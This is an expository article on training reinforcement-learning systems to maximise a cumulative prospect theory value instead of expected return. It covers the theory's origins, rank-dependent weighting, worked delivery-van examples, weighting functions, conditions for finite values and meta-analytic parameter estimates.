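# Training decision-making systems on cumulative prospect theory instead of expected reward

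## Expected reward, risk and the origins of cumulative prospect theory

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) is a model of how people judge risky options. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published it in 1992. In the model, a person sees outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, feels a loss more than a gain of the same size, and gives rare extreme outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. Economists use CPT to describe human choices. Since the mid-2010s, some computer scientists have also used it as a training objective. They train a system to maximize the value that CPT assigns to its rewards instead of the average reward, which is the standard objective.

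### Rewards, policies and the average

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. For example, a computer driving a delivery van might have to choose at the depot between a ring road and a tunnel. The ring road uses $19 of fuel but always gets the parcel there on time, and the customer pays $100. The tunnel costs almost nothing, but it is open on only 85% of days. On those days the customer pays $100; on the others the parcel arrives late and the customer pays nothing.

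Each payment or cost is a reward, the score for one step. The return is the sum of the rewards in one run, which is $81 by the ring road and either $100 or $0 by the tunnel. A trajectory is the run's sequence of states, actions and rewards. A policy is the rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance ("take the tunnel with probability 0.3"). The whole set-up is called a Markov decision process. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The van's trip is so short that the discount factor can be 1, which leaves later rewards at full value. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the van got there.

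In much of machine learning, "loss" means a quantity that training is meant to minimize, but in prospect theory it means any outcome below the reference point. A delivery that earns $50 is therefore a loss to an owner who expected $81.

Standard training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible trajectories, weighted by probability. The expected return is 81 for the ring road and 0.85 × 100 = 85 for the tunnel, so a van trained this way takes the tunnel.

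There are good reasons for this habit. Over a thousand deliveries, the total will be close to a thousand times the average, and the owner of a large fleet cares about the total. The average also makes computation easier. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the value of a long sequence of decisions splits into the next reward and the value of what follows. This split is the Bellman equation, and it lets a computer solve a long problem one step at a time. The practice also draws support from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Michael Bowling and colleagues set out to determine whether this is true.

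The argument from large numbers has little force for a customer who sends one parcel and badly needs it to arrive.

### One pair of gambles, three criteria

A risk functional is a rule that turns the probability distribution of a reward or loss into one number. The simplest is the average. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) treats the average, conditional value at risk and CPT as risk functionals.

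Expected utility is the average of a function of the outcome. Suppose the function is the square root, so that each further dollar adds less than the one before. The ring road then scores √81 = 9, which is higher than the tunnel's 0.85 × √100 = 8.5.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst given fraction of outcomes. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced the usual way of computing it in 2000. For a random loss X, *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) defines CVaR at level α as the smallest value that

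ν + E[(X − ν)⁺] / (1 − α)

can take as the threshold ν varies. Here (X − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not, and 1 − α is the fraction of bad outcomes that count. For the van it is simpler to work with dollars earned. In the worst tenth of cases the ring road still earns 81 and the tunnel earns nothing.

The difference between the last two criteria shows up if the customer adds a $44 bonus for parcels that come through the tunnel on time:

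| Option | Average | Expected utility (square root) | CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road: 81 for certain | 81 | 9 | 81 |
| Tunnel: 100 with probability 0.85, otherwise 0 | 85 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Tunnel with bonus: 144 with probability 0.85, otherwise 0 | 122.4 | 10.2 | 0 |

The bonus reverses the ranking by expected utility. It does not change CVaR, and neither would a bonus of a million dollars, because CVaR is calculated only from the worst tenth of outcomes.

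Expected utility transforms outcomes but not their probabilities. CVaR changes only the probabilities, multiplying those of the worst tenth of outcomes by ten and setting the rest to zero. It is therefore a distortion risk measure, a risk functional that distorts cumulative probabilities. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) includes the plain average in this family as the case with no distortion, and describes CPT as a generalisation that handles gains and losses separately.

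### The Allais choices

Expected utility was the leading theory of rational choice for decades after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it axioms in the 1940s, and reinforcement learning inherited it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, describes maximizing the expected sum of rewards as an instance of the "maximum expected utility" principle. A designer can represent some kinds of risk aversion by curving the utility function, but in 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that no utility function can explain.

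In the first choice, one option is $1 million for certain. The other offers a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. In the second choice, one option is an 11% chance of $1 million and the other a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Here most people go for the $5 million. Write u for the utility function and count in millions. The two preferences then require:

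First choice: u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Second choice: 0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two conclusions contradict each other whatever the shape of u, because expected utility is linear in probabilities. It therefore requires an increase from 99% to 100% to matter as much as one from 10% to 11%, but most people do not weigh the two equally.

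Money managers show the pattern too. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 of them at a workshop two problems with payoffs that depended on the change in the Dow Jones index by the next day's close. In the first problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that paid $75,000 if the change was above 35 points, $25,000 if it was below 30 and nothing in between. The second problem removed the $25,000 that both options had paid for a change below 30, and 77% preferred the bet with the $75,000 prize. Of the managers, 53% made both of these choices, which together violate expected utility. Among 98 Stanford students who faced similar choices about a football game, some of them for real money, 46% showed the same inconsistency.

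### The fault in the 1979 theory

Kahneman and Tversky had published their first answer, prospect theory, in 1979. It replaced final wealth with gains and losses from a reference point, and it replaced each probability with a decision weight. For a gamble with both gains and losses, the value was

w(p₁) v(x₁) + … + w(pₙ) v(xₙ),

where v is the value function, which gives the felt value of a gain or loss, and w is the probability weighting function. The function w raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. This accommodates the Allais choices, since a 1% chance of ending with nothing now weighs more than one hundredth.

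The formula weights each outcome's probability separately, without regard to the other outcomes, and that has a bad consequence when there are many of them. Fennema and Wakker (1997), in *Original and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, illustrate it with a gamble of 20 equally likely outcomes: −10, 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 180. Each has probability 0.05, and the mean is 85. If w(0.05) is larger than 0.05, as experimenters commonly find, every one of the 20 outcomes is overweighted, and with the usual value functions the gamble is worth more than a certain 85. Fennema and Wakker call it very implausible that people would choose that way. (Kahneman and Tversky had stated their formula only for gambles with at most two nonzero outcomes; the extension to more is a straightforward one that they suggested and others often used.)

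Preferring the gamble to its mean of 85 is odd but not illogical, since the gamble pays more than 85 half the time. The weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman later fitted to gains gives w(0.05) ≈ 0.13, so the 20 weights add up to about 2.6, while the probabilities add up to 1. The outcomes sum to 1,700, so if the value function equals the money, the gamble is worth about 0.13 × 1,700 = 221. This ranks the gamble above a certain 180, which is an error of logic because the gamble can never pay more than 180.

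This violates first-order stochastic dominance, a condition that almost every theorist wants to keep. It requires that a gamble not rank below another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every possible amount. Kahneman and Tversky knew of the problem and assumed an "editing" phase before the valuation, in which people notice and discard obviously dominated options. That protects the theory's predictions about people, up to a point, but the safeguard is outside the formula, so an optimiser that only maximises the formula would still take the dominated gamble.

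### Weighting by rank

John Quiggin, then a civil servant at Australia's Bureau of Agricultural Economics, fixed the fault. In *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, Quiggin (2022) recalls that he started from a 1977 model by Handa, which weighted probabilities one by one and had the same fault, and that the journal that published it received many comments pointing this out. He proposed that an outcome's weight should depend on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability.

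In an example from the original work, someone's wage is equally likely to be any amount from $20,000.01 to $21,000.00, and there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. The chance of earning exactly $20,439.72 is also 1 in 100,000, yet it seems reasonable to give special weight only to the million.

The model that Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, put forward is now known as rank-dependent utility. It applies the weighting function to cumulative probabilities. In the version that CPT uses for gains, the weight of an outcome is

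w(probability of that outcome or better) − w(probability of something strictly better).

The weights are differences along a single curve that runs from 0 to 1, so they always add up to 1. A gamble's value builds up from its lowest outcome to its highest, and each step up adds some utility, multiplied by w of the probability of getting an outcome at least that high. Dominance now holds because a gamble that dominates another has an equal or higher probability of reaching every step, and since w is increasing, its value cannot be lower.

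Quiggin's first set of axioms did not quite yield the model, and Quiggin and Wakker corrected the error in 1994. By then several others, including Allais, had independently arrived at the same formula.

Tversky and Kahneman adopted the cumulative method in 1992 and applied it separately to gains and losses. A gain's weight depends on the chance of doing at least as well, and a loss's weight depends on the chance of doing at least as badly. The weighting functions for gains (w⁺) and losses (w⁻) may differ. In their example, a player rolls a die, wins the number rolled in dollars if it is even, and loses that amount if it is odd. The worst outcome, −5, gets the weight w⁻(1/6), and the smallest gain, 2, gets w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3). The CPT value is the weighted sum over gains and losses. When a gamble has both, its weights need not add up to 1.

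In the 20-outcome gamble, the top prize of 180 keeps its large weight of about 0.13. The outcome of 100 gets w⁺(0.45) − w⁺(0.40), which on the same fitted curve is about 0.025, half its probability. Only the extreme outcomes are overweighted. This weighting and the value function together produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. People avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, so the same person can buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

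The new weighting also fits some data better. Fennema and Wakker reexamined two experiments by the psychologist Lola Lopes. In the first, students compared two lotteries whose extreme outcomes were −$200 and $200. Each extreme had a 10% chance in one lottery and a 25% chance in the other. The students judged in which lottery it would help more to turn a ticket worth −$200 into one worth $200. The 10% lottery was chosen by 84% of Lopes's students and 63% of those in a replication, as CPT predicts, because it gives more weight to changes far out in the tails. The 1979 formula can fit this result with a differently shaped curve, but by their analysis, no curve makes it fit the second experiment.

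People sometimes choose a dominated option when the dominance is hard to see. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that cumulative prospect theory, unlike the original version, could not explain this. That is a defect in a theory meant to describe people, but hardly one in a training objective.

### Into reinforcement learning

In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2016, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) say they were the first to combine cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with reinforcement learning. They focused on systems whose results affect people, such as traffic lights. They recast the Allais choices as a choice between signal policies with different throughputs of vehicles, and concluded that expected utility could not represent what road users want. They proposed instead choosing the policy whose return has the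 highest CPT value, which equals the ordinary average when neither outcomes nor probabilities are distorted.

The one close forerunner, Lin (2013), defined a CPT measure for Markov decision processes, but the measure was nested and assumed known transition probabilities. Prashanth and colleagues dropped both the nesting and the assumption. Without the nesting they had no Bellman equation, so they estimated the CPT value from samples of the return and improved the policy by a gradient method.

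The idea was tested on traffic lights in a simulated road network. The reference point was the delay under lights with fixed timings, so a shorter delay counted as a gain and a longer one as a loss. Policies trained on the CPT value scored highest, followed by policies trained with the value function but no probability weighting, and then by policies trained on the average delay. The score was the CPT value itself, and no actual road users judged the lights, so this order mainly confirms that the optimiser worked.

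## Writing down the CPT value

To train a system on cumulative prospect theory, a designer must first choose a reference point, two functions that measure how large gains and losses feel, and two functions that distort probabilities. The CPT value uses these choices to assign one number to any distribution of returns.

The notation here follows Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*. The reference point is x₀, and the value functions for gains and losses, U⁺ and U⁻, are never negative. For an outcome x,

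u⁺(x) = U⁺(x − x₀) if x is above x₀, and 0 otherwise;

u⁻(x) = U⁻(x₀ − x) if x is below x₀, and 0 otherwise.

Since u⁻ expresses the badness of a loss as a positive number, the formula has to subtract it later.

Most work uses the power functions that Tversky and Kahneman fitted, U⁺(y) = y^a and U⁻(y) = λy^a, with a = 0.88 and loss aversion λ = 2.25. A gain of 100 then has a felt value of 57.5, and a gain of 200 has 105.9, a little less than twice as much. A loss of 100 counts for 129.5.

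When Tversky and Kahneman multiplied the outcomes of a gamble by a constant, its cash equivalent, the sure amount that people found equally attractive, grew by roughly the same factor. They stated that only power functions have this property, which is a reason to choose them. According to *Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010), the proof came later and also showed that the exponent must be the same for gains and losses. A designer can therefore measure rewards in cents instead of dollars without changing which policy is best, as long as the reference point changes units too.

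The weighting functions are w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses. Each maps a probability to a number between 0 and 1, never decreases as the probability rises, and maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1.

### A sum and an integral

If there are finitely many outcomes, sort them from worst to best as x₁, …, x_K, with probabilities p₁, …, p_K, and let the first l be the losses. The CPT value is

C(X) = Σ πᵢ⁺ u⁺(xᵢ) over the gains (i > l) − Σ πᵢ⁻ u⁻(xᵢ) over the losses (i ≤ l),

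with the decision weights

πᵢ⁺ = w⁺(pᵢ + … + p_K) − w⁺(pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_K),

πᵢ⁻ = w⁻(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w⁻(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the owner of the delivery van regards the ring road's $81 as normal, so x₀ = 81. A third route returns $31, $131 or $181 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. We calculate its CPT value as follows, using Tversky and Kahneman's weighting functions (given below).

| Return | Gain or loss | Decision weight | Felt size | Contribution |
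|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | −50 | w⁻(0.2) = 0.257 | 70.35 | −18.08 |
| 131 | +50 | w⁺(0.8) − w⁺(0.3) = 0.607 − 0.318 = 0.289 | 31.27 | +9.04 |
| 181 | +100 | w⁺(0.3) = 0.318 | 57.54 | +18.32 |

The total is 9.28, the same value as a sure gain of about $12.60. The average gain on this route is $45, so the owner would give up most of that average to avoid the risk.

A long run can end in far too many different returns to list. For the general case there is an integral:

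C(X) = ∫₀^∞ w⁺(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫₀^∞ w⁻(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz.

Here P(u⁺(X) > z) is a tail probability, the chance that the felt gain exceeds z. Plotting it against z gives a falling curve, and the area under that curve is the average felt gain. CPT changes the shape of the curve by applying the weighting function to each tail probability before integrating.

On the third route, the felt gain exceeds z with probability 0.8 for z below 31.27, and with probability 0.3 for z from 31.27 up to 57.54. The first integral is 31.27 × w⁺(0.8) + 26.28 × w⁺(0.3) = 18.99 + 8.37 = 27.36, which equals the sum of the two gains in the table. The second integral is 70.35 × w⁻(0.2) = 18.08, and subtracting it from the first again gives 9.28. The results match because both methods measure the same area, which the sum divides into one horizontal layer per outcome and the integral into vertical slices.

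Prashanth and colleagues subtract the losses in the integral, but they add the loss terms in their formula for finitely many outcomes and in the estimate they build from it. Adding them would be correct if u⁻ were negative, but they define it as non-negative. With the plus sign, the third route scores 45.4 instead of 9.3. Doubling the loss to $100 would raise the score to 60.6, even though the true value drops to −5.9, so a system trained on this formula would seek out losses. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula with the minus sign.

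### The two usual weighting functions

Tversky and Kahneman's function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

They used γ = 0.61 for gains and put δ = 0.69 in its place for losses, the median estimates from 25 graduate students. The main alternative comes from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, who derived it from axioms about choice:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), with γ between 0 and 1.

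Both curves have an inverse-S shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. Prelec's curve always crosses the diagonal, where weight equals probability, at p = 1/e (about 0.37). Changing β in the two-parameter version, exp(−β(−ln p)^γ), moves the crossing.

| Probability | Tversky–Kahneman, gains (0.61) | Tversky–Kahneman, losses (0.69) | Prelec (0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 7.9% |
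| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% | 44.9% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 94.1% |

The first and last columns differ even though they use the same exponent, so an exponent fitted to one function should not be used in the other.

Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found numerically that Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function is not increasing everywhere when γ is 0.278 or less. Over part of the probability range, a better chance of a prize lowers the value of the gamble, which brings back the violations of dominance that the cumulative method was meant to remove. Rieger and Wang proved that the function increases throughout when γ is at least 0.5, and most experiments have given values of 0.3 or more. This is therefore mainly a problem for someone who tunes γ freely by computer. Prelec's function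 increases for every γ.

A more serious doubt concerns very rare events. Tversky and Kahneman reported a reasonably good fit for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami collect evidence of neglect. In one study from 1978, subjects could insure against losses with the same expected size but different probabilities, and below a certain probability far fewer of them bought insurance. Both weighting functions do the opposite. The ratio of weight to probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, and at one in a million Tversky and Kahneman's function for gains already multiplies the probability by about 219. A system trained with it thus gives the greatest exaggeration to the events for which there is least evidence that people exaggerate them. (Such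 events are also the hardest to estimate from samples.)

### Deriving the fourfold pattern

Compare a probability p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, with the sure amount px, which has the same average. The gamble is worth w⁺(p)x^a and the sure amount (px)^a, so the gamble wins if

w⁺(p) > p^a.

For losses, the gamble is worth −λw⁻(p)x^a and the sure loss is worth −λ(px)^a, so the gamble is better if w⁻(p) < p^a. The size of the stake, x, and loss aversion, λ, cancel, so the choice depends only on the probability.

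At p = 0.01, p^a is 0.017, well below both weights in the table. A 1% chance of winning 100 is worth 3.18, so it is preferable to a sure gain of 1, which is worth 1.00. A 1% chance of losing 100 is worth −5.14, so a sure loss of 1, worth −2.25, is preferable. At p = 0.5, p^a is 0.54 and both weights are smaller, so a sure gain of 50 is preferable to a 50% chance of winning 100, and a 50% chance of losing 100 is preferable to a sure loss of 50.

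The preference switches at a probability of about 0.24 for both gains and losses. Below that probability, the risky option has the higher CPT value for gains, and the sure option has the higher value for losses. Above it, these preferences reverse. If felt value were proportional to money, the switch for gains would come at about 0.34, where the weighting function crosses the diagonal. The curvature of the value function lowers the switch point by making large prizes less attractive.

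The cash equivalents of gambles on $100 show all four cases. The last column gives the medians that Tversky and Kahneman observed.

| Gamble | Average | Cash equivalent by the formula | Median of 25 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100 | 5 | 10.0 | 14 |
| 95% chance of winning 100 | 95 | 76.9 | 78 |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | −5 | −8.3 | −8 |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | −95 | −83.1 | −84 |

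The formula was fitted to these subjects' choices, so the agreement is not an independent test. But the pattern also appears in the choices themselves. When the chance of a gain was at most 10%, 78% of the choices were risk-seeking. When it was at least 50%, 88% were risk-averse. For losses, 80% were risk-averse at the low probabilities and 87% were risk-seeking at the high ones. Of the 25 subjects, 22 individually showed the whole pattern.

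Loss aversion matters when a gamble has both gains and losses. An even bet to win or lose $100 is worth 0.421 × 57.5 − 0.454 × 129.5, or about −35. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), it would be worth about −2. By the formula, the prize would have to be $274 to offset an even chance of losing $100. The median subject asked for $202, so in this case the standard parameters overstate the caution of the subjects they were estimated from.

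Some papers on CPT in reinforcement learning misstate the fourfold pattern. Prashanth and colleagues illustrated the theory with a choice between a sure $500 and a 50% chance of $1,000. They wrote that people take the sure gain, but take the gamble when the amounts are losses. The standard parameters agree, since 50% is above the switching point. Ramasubramanian and colleagues made the same claim about a sure $500 and a 10% chance of $5,000. Lepel and Barakat borrowed the example, changing it to a sure $100 and a 1% chance of $10,000. Both of these probabilities are below the switching point, where the standard parameters predict that people take the gamble for gains and the sure option for losses. In Lepel and Barakat's version, the sure gain has a CPT value of 57.5 and the gamble 183. The sure loss has a value of −129.5 and the risky one −296.

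Tversky and Kahneman's subjects also valued such long shots highly, putting a 1% chance of $400 at $12, three times its average payoff. Lepel and Barakat later say that people may prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million to a sure dollar. This is the same kind of choice as in their first example, but here their answer is correct. A designer who relied on the first example would expect a CPT-trained system to avoid long shots, but the system will value them above their average payoff.

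### Special cases

Many other risk functionals are special cases of the CPT value. In this table, "plain" means that felt value equals the amount of money (x₀ = 0 and λ = 1), and q is the fraction of worst outcomes that counts.

| Criterion | Value functions | w⁺(p) | w⁻(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | plain | p | p |
| Expected utility | any | p | p |
| Distortion risk measure | plain | any g(p) | 1 − g(1 − p) |
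| CVaR | plain | 1 − w⁻(1 − p) | p/q up to q, then 1 |
| VaR | plain | 1 − w⁻(1 − p) | 0 below q, then 1 |

VaR, or value at risk, is the return at the edge of the worst fraction q of outcomes, while CVaR is the average return within that fraction. Suppose the van earns $100 on the 95% of days when the tunnel is open and nothing otherwise. With q = 0.1, CVaR's function gives w⁺(0.95) = 1 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 and a value of $50. This is the correct average, since half of the worst tenth of outcomes are $0 and half are $100. VaR's function gives w⁺(0.95) = 1 and a value of $100.

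CVaR's weighting function is continuous, although Lepel and Barakat describe both it and VaR's as discontinuous. It rises in a straight line to 1 at q and stays there, whereas VaR's jumps from 0 to 1 at q. The difference matters because some guarantees, including one of Prashanth and colleagues' convergence results, require a weighting function with a bounded slope. CVaR's function has a slope of at most 1/q, so it meets this condition, but VaR's does not.

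They also list variance among the special cases, but it cannot be one if the value and weighting functions meet their conditions. A sure 10 dominates an even chance of 0 or 10, which dominates a sure 0, and a CPT value has to respect that order. The variances are 0, 25 and 0, so ranking by variance breaks the order whether higher or lower variance is preferred. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) notes more generally that most practical measures of variability are not monotone, and represents them with distortion functions that can decrease as well as increase.

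### Why distortion risk measures tie losses to gains

A distortion risk measure uses a single function g for the whole distribution. *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (2021) gives a definition that, after a change of sign, reads

ρ(X) = ∫₀^∞ g(P(X > x)) dx − ∫₋∞^0 [1 − g(P(X > x))] dx.

The first integral is the gain part of a CPT value with w⁺ = g. In the second, if p is P(X ≤ x), the chance of doing at least as badly as x, then P(X > x) is 1 − p and the expression in brackets is 1 − g(1 − p). This is the weighting function for losses, so choosing g determines it too.

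If g is Tversky and Kahneman's function for gains, an even chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.42, so an even chance of a loss must get 0.58. A system with this objective would choose a certain loss of $50 over an even chance of losing $100, but people usually prefer the gamble. In Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, all 25 subjects gave even chances a weight below one half for both gains and losses. No distortion risk measure can reproduce this pattern, but CPT can because w⁺ and w⁻ are chosen separately. A distortion risk measure is a single Choquet integral (an integral over distorted probabilities), while a CPT value is the sum of two.

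The tie also makes the reference point irrelevant to a distortion risk measure. Suppose felt value is plain money and the reference point goes up by a dollar. Every gain shrinks by a dollar and every loss grows by a dollar. To a first approximation, the value falls by w⁺(chance of a gain) + w⁻(chance of a loss). Under the tie, these two weights add up to 1 (leaving aside outcomes exactly at the reference point), so every gamble loses exactly one dollar of value and the ranking stays the same. With Tversky and Kahneman's functions, a gamble with even chances of gain and loss would lose only about 87 cents, and other gambles would lose different amounts, so the ranking can change.

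Human choices depend on the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman asked what prize would make an even chance of losing $50 or winning the prize as attractive as an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. The median answer was $112, so subjects wanted $62 more in winnings to accept $30 more in losses. They then added $70 to the three given amounts, which turned all the losses into gains. Subjects now wanted only $29 more in the larger gain to accept $30 less in the smaller one. Under any distortion risk measure, the added amount would be the same in both problems.

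This flexibility means that CPT lacks some convenient properties. In finance, a risk measure is "coherent" if it respects dominance, if adding a sure amount changes it by exactly that amount, if doubling the stakes doubles it, and if two risks combined are never worse than the two taken separately. Ramasubramanian and colleagues note that CPT generally fails the conditions on adding a sure amount and combining risks. They say it satisfies the doubling condition, but this is true only when felt value is proportional to money. With a = 0.88, doubling every gain and loss multiplies the CPT value by 1.84, although it does double the cash equivalent.

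### When the value is infinite

The CPT value can be infinite even when the average is finite, if extreme outcomes are likely enough and the weighting function is steep enough near zero. In Prashanth and colleagues' example, the felt gain exceeds z with probability 1/z² for every z above 1, and w(p) = p^(1/3). The average felt gain is 1 + ∫₁^∞ z^(−2) dz = 2. The distorted tail probability is z^(−2/3), which falls so slowly that its integral from 1 to infinity is infinite.

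Rieger and Wang show that a gamble with a finite average has a finite CPT value if a < γ for gains and the exponent of the value function for losses is below δ. When this condition fails, some gambles with a finite average have an infinite CPT value. The standard parameters violate the condition, since 0.88 is larger than both 0.61 and 0.69. Of the seven experimental studies that Rieger and Wang compare, only two gave estimates that satisfy it.

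Some gambles have a finite average gain but an infinite CPT value. If the chance of winning more than x falls off like x^(−k), the average is finite only when k > 1. The chance that the felt gain x^a exceeds z then falls off like z^(−k/a). Near zero, Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function behaves like p^γ, so the distorted tail falls off like z^(−kγ/a), and the area under it is finite only if k > a/γ. With the standard parameters, a/γ is about 1.44, so the average is finite and the CPT value infinite when k is between 1 and 1.44.

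Prelec's function is worse because it shrinks more slowly than any power of p as p approaches zero, so every tail of the form x^(−k) gives an infinite value, however large k is. Rieger and Wang's condition can seem to cover Prelec's function because they apply w⁺ to the probability of doing at most as well as x, whereas Tversky and Kahneman apply it to the probability of doing at least as well. Rieger and Wang's condition therefore depends on the curve near p = 1 instead of near p = 0. Tversky and Kahneman's function follows the same power at both ends, so the condition holds for it under either convention.

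One remedy is a weighting function with a finite slope at 0 and 1. Rieger and Wang propose a cubic polynomial, which in its simplest version is

w(p) = (4 − 4b)p³ − (6 − 6b)p² + (3 − 2b)p, with b between 0 and 1.

Its slope at zero is 3 − 2b, so it can never multiply a small probability by more than 3. This guarantees a finite value whenever the average is finite, but it removes part of the fourfold pattern. With a = 0.88, a long shot is worth as much as receiving its average for certain only if its probability p is multiplied by p^(−0.12), and that factor exceeds 3 when p is below about one in 10,000. The formula therefore values such lottery tickets below their fair price, though many people would gladly buy them at that price. Rieger and Wang also suggest choosing γ > a, capping felt value, or admitting only distributions whose tails fall off quickly.

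In reinforcement learning, outcomes usually have a limit. Lepel and Barakat assume a finite number of steps with bounded rewards, so the return is bounded and the CPT value is always finite. The limit can still have a large effect on the CPT value. In Prashanth and colleagues' example, limiting the felt gain to 1,000 gives a CPT value of 28 and limiting it to a million gives 298, while the average is just under 2 in both cases.

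## Setting the reference point and the parameters

A designer who adopts Tversky and Kahneman's functions still has to set five numbers: the reference point x₀, the exponent a, loss aversion λ, and the weighting exponents γ for gains and δ for losses. Lepel and Barakat assume that the value and weighting functions are already known from experts, surveys or earlier studies of the people concerned, and leave inferring them to future work. Harrison and Swarthout (2016) remark in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that much of the economics literature estimates only some of the parameters or takes values from prior studies.

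### Where the 1992 medians came from

The parameter values usually come from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment. They recruited 12 men and 13 women, graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory. Each attended three one-hour sessions several days apart and received $25 regardless of their choices.

A computer showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, next to seven sure amounts. The subject chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list of seven amounts covered the range where the subject had switched between the gamble and the sure amount, and the midpoint between the lowest accepted amount and the highest rejected one became the gamble's cash equivalent. There were 28 gambles with gains and 28 with losses. Only six further problems involved mixed gambles, which offer both a gain and a loss. Mixed gambles are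 needed to measure loss aversion because λ cancels out of choices between losses alone.

Tversky and Kahneman then fitted the parameters to each subject separately by nonlinear regression and reported the medians. They called estimating such a complex model "problematic" and said they had therefore concentrated on the qualitative pattern. They gave no measure of how much the parameters varied between subjects. The answers were also noisy. Subjects valued six of the gambles twice, in different sessions, and the correlation between the two valuations averaged only 0.55.

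### Later estimates

There is now much more evidence on loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles that appeared between 1992 and 2017. The mean λ was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102, so 2.25 is somewhat high, even as an average. The distribution is also skewed. The earlier discussion paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), gives a median of 1.69 for the raw estimates, 94% of which were above 1.

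Two earlier meta-analyses that they describe arrived at lower figures. One, by Neumann and Böckenholt, covered 33 studies of how consumers choose brands and obtained 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. The other, by Walasek and colleagues, fitted a single version of CPT to the original data from 17 articles and obtained 1.31. That figure is more relevant for someone who will use λ in that exact formula, but it comes from only 19 estimates, which varied a great deal.

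The remaining parameters have had their own meta-analysis. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 subjects in 69 countries. Converted to the notation used here, the mean exponent of the value function was 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so felt value bends considerably more than with the standard 0.88. The mean sensitivity to probability, which plays the part of γ, was 0.68, where 1 would mean no inverse-S distortion. About a third of the estimates used Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and most of the others used Prelec's or a third form,

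w(p) = κp^γ / (κp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

in which κ raises or lowers the whole curve. The average of 0.68 mixes these functions, so it is a rough guide to the γ of any one of them.

Inverse-S weighting is the most dependable of these findings. Imai and colleagues estimate a 99.2% probability that a new study of gains would find it. Its strength is much harder to predict. Study characteristics such as subjects, location and method accounted for only 21.5% of the variation in sensitivity between studies and 49.5% of the variation in curvature. The best single predictor was how the experimenters asked their questions. Studies that used lists of sure amounts, as the 1992 experiment did, tended to find less curvature and stronger distortion than studies that used single choices between two options. The parameters a designer takes from a study therefore partly reflect how its questions were asked.

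Differences between countries are also large. Rieger, Wang and Hens (2017), in *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey*, asked people at universities in 53 countries the same questions about lotteries. They report differences that are "to some extent robust" and related to economic conditions and culture. *Risk Preferences Around the World* (2015), which used the same survey, reports that in all 53 countries people on average avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses.

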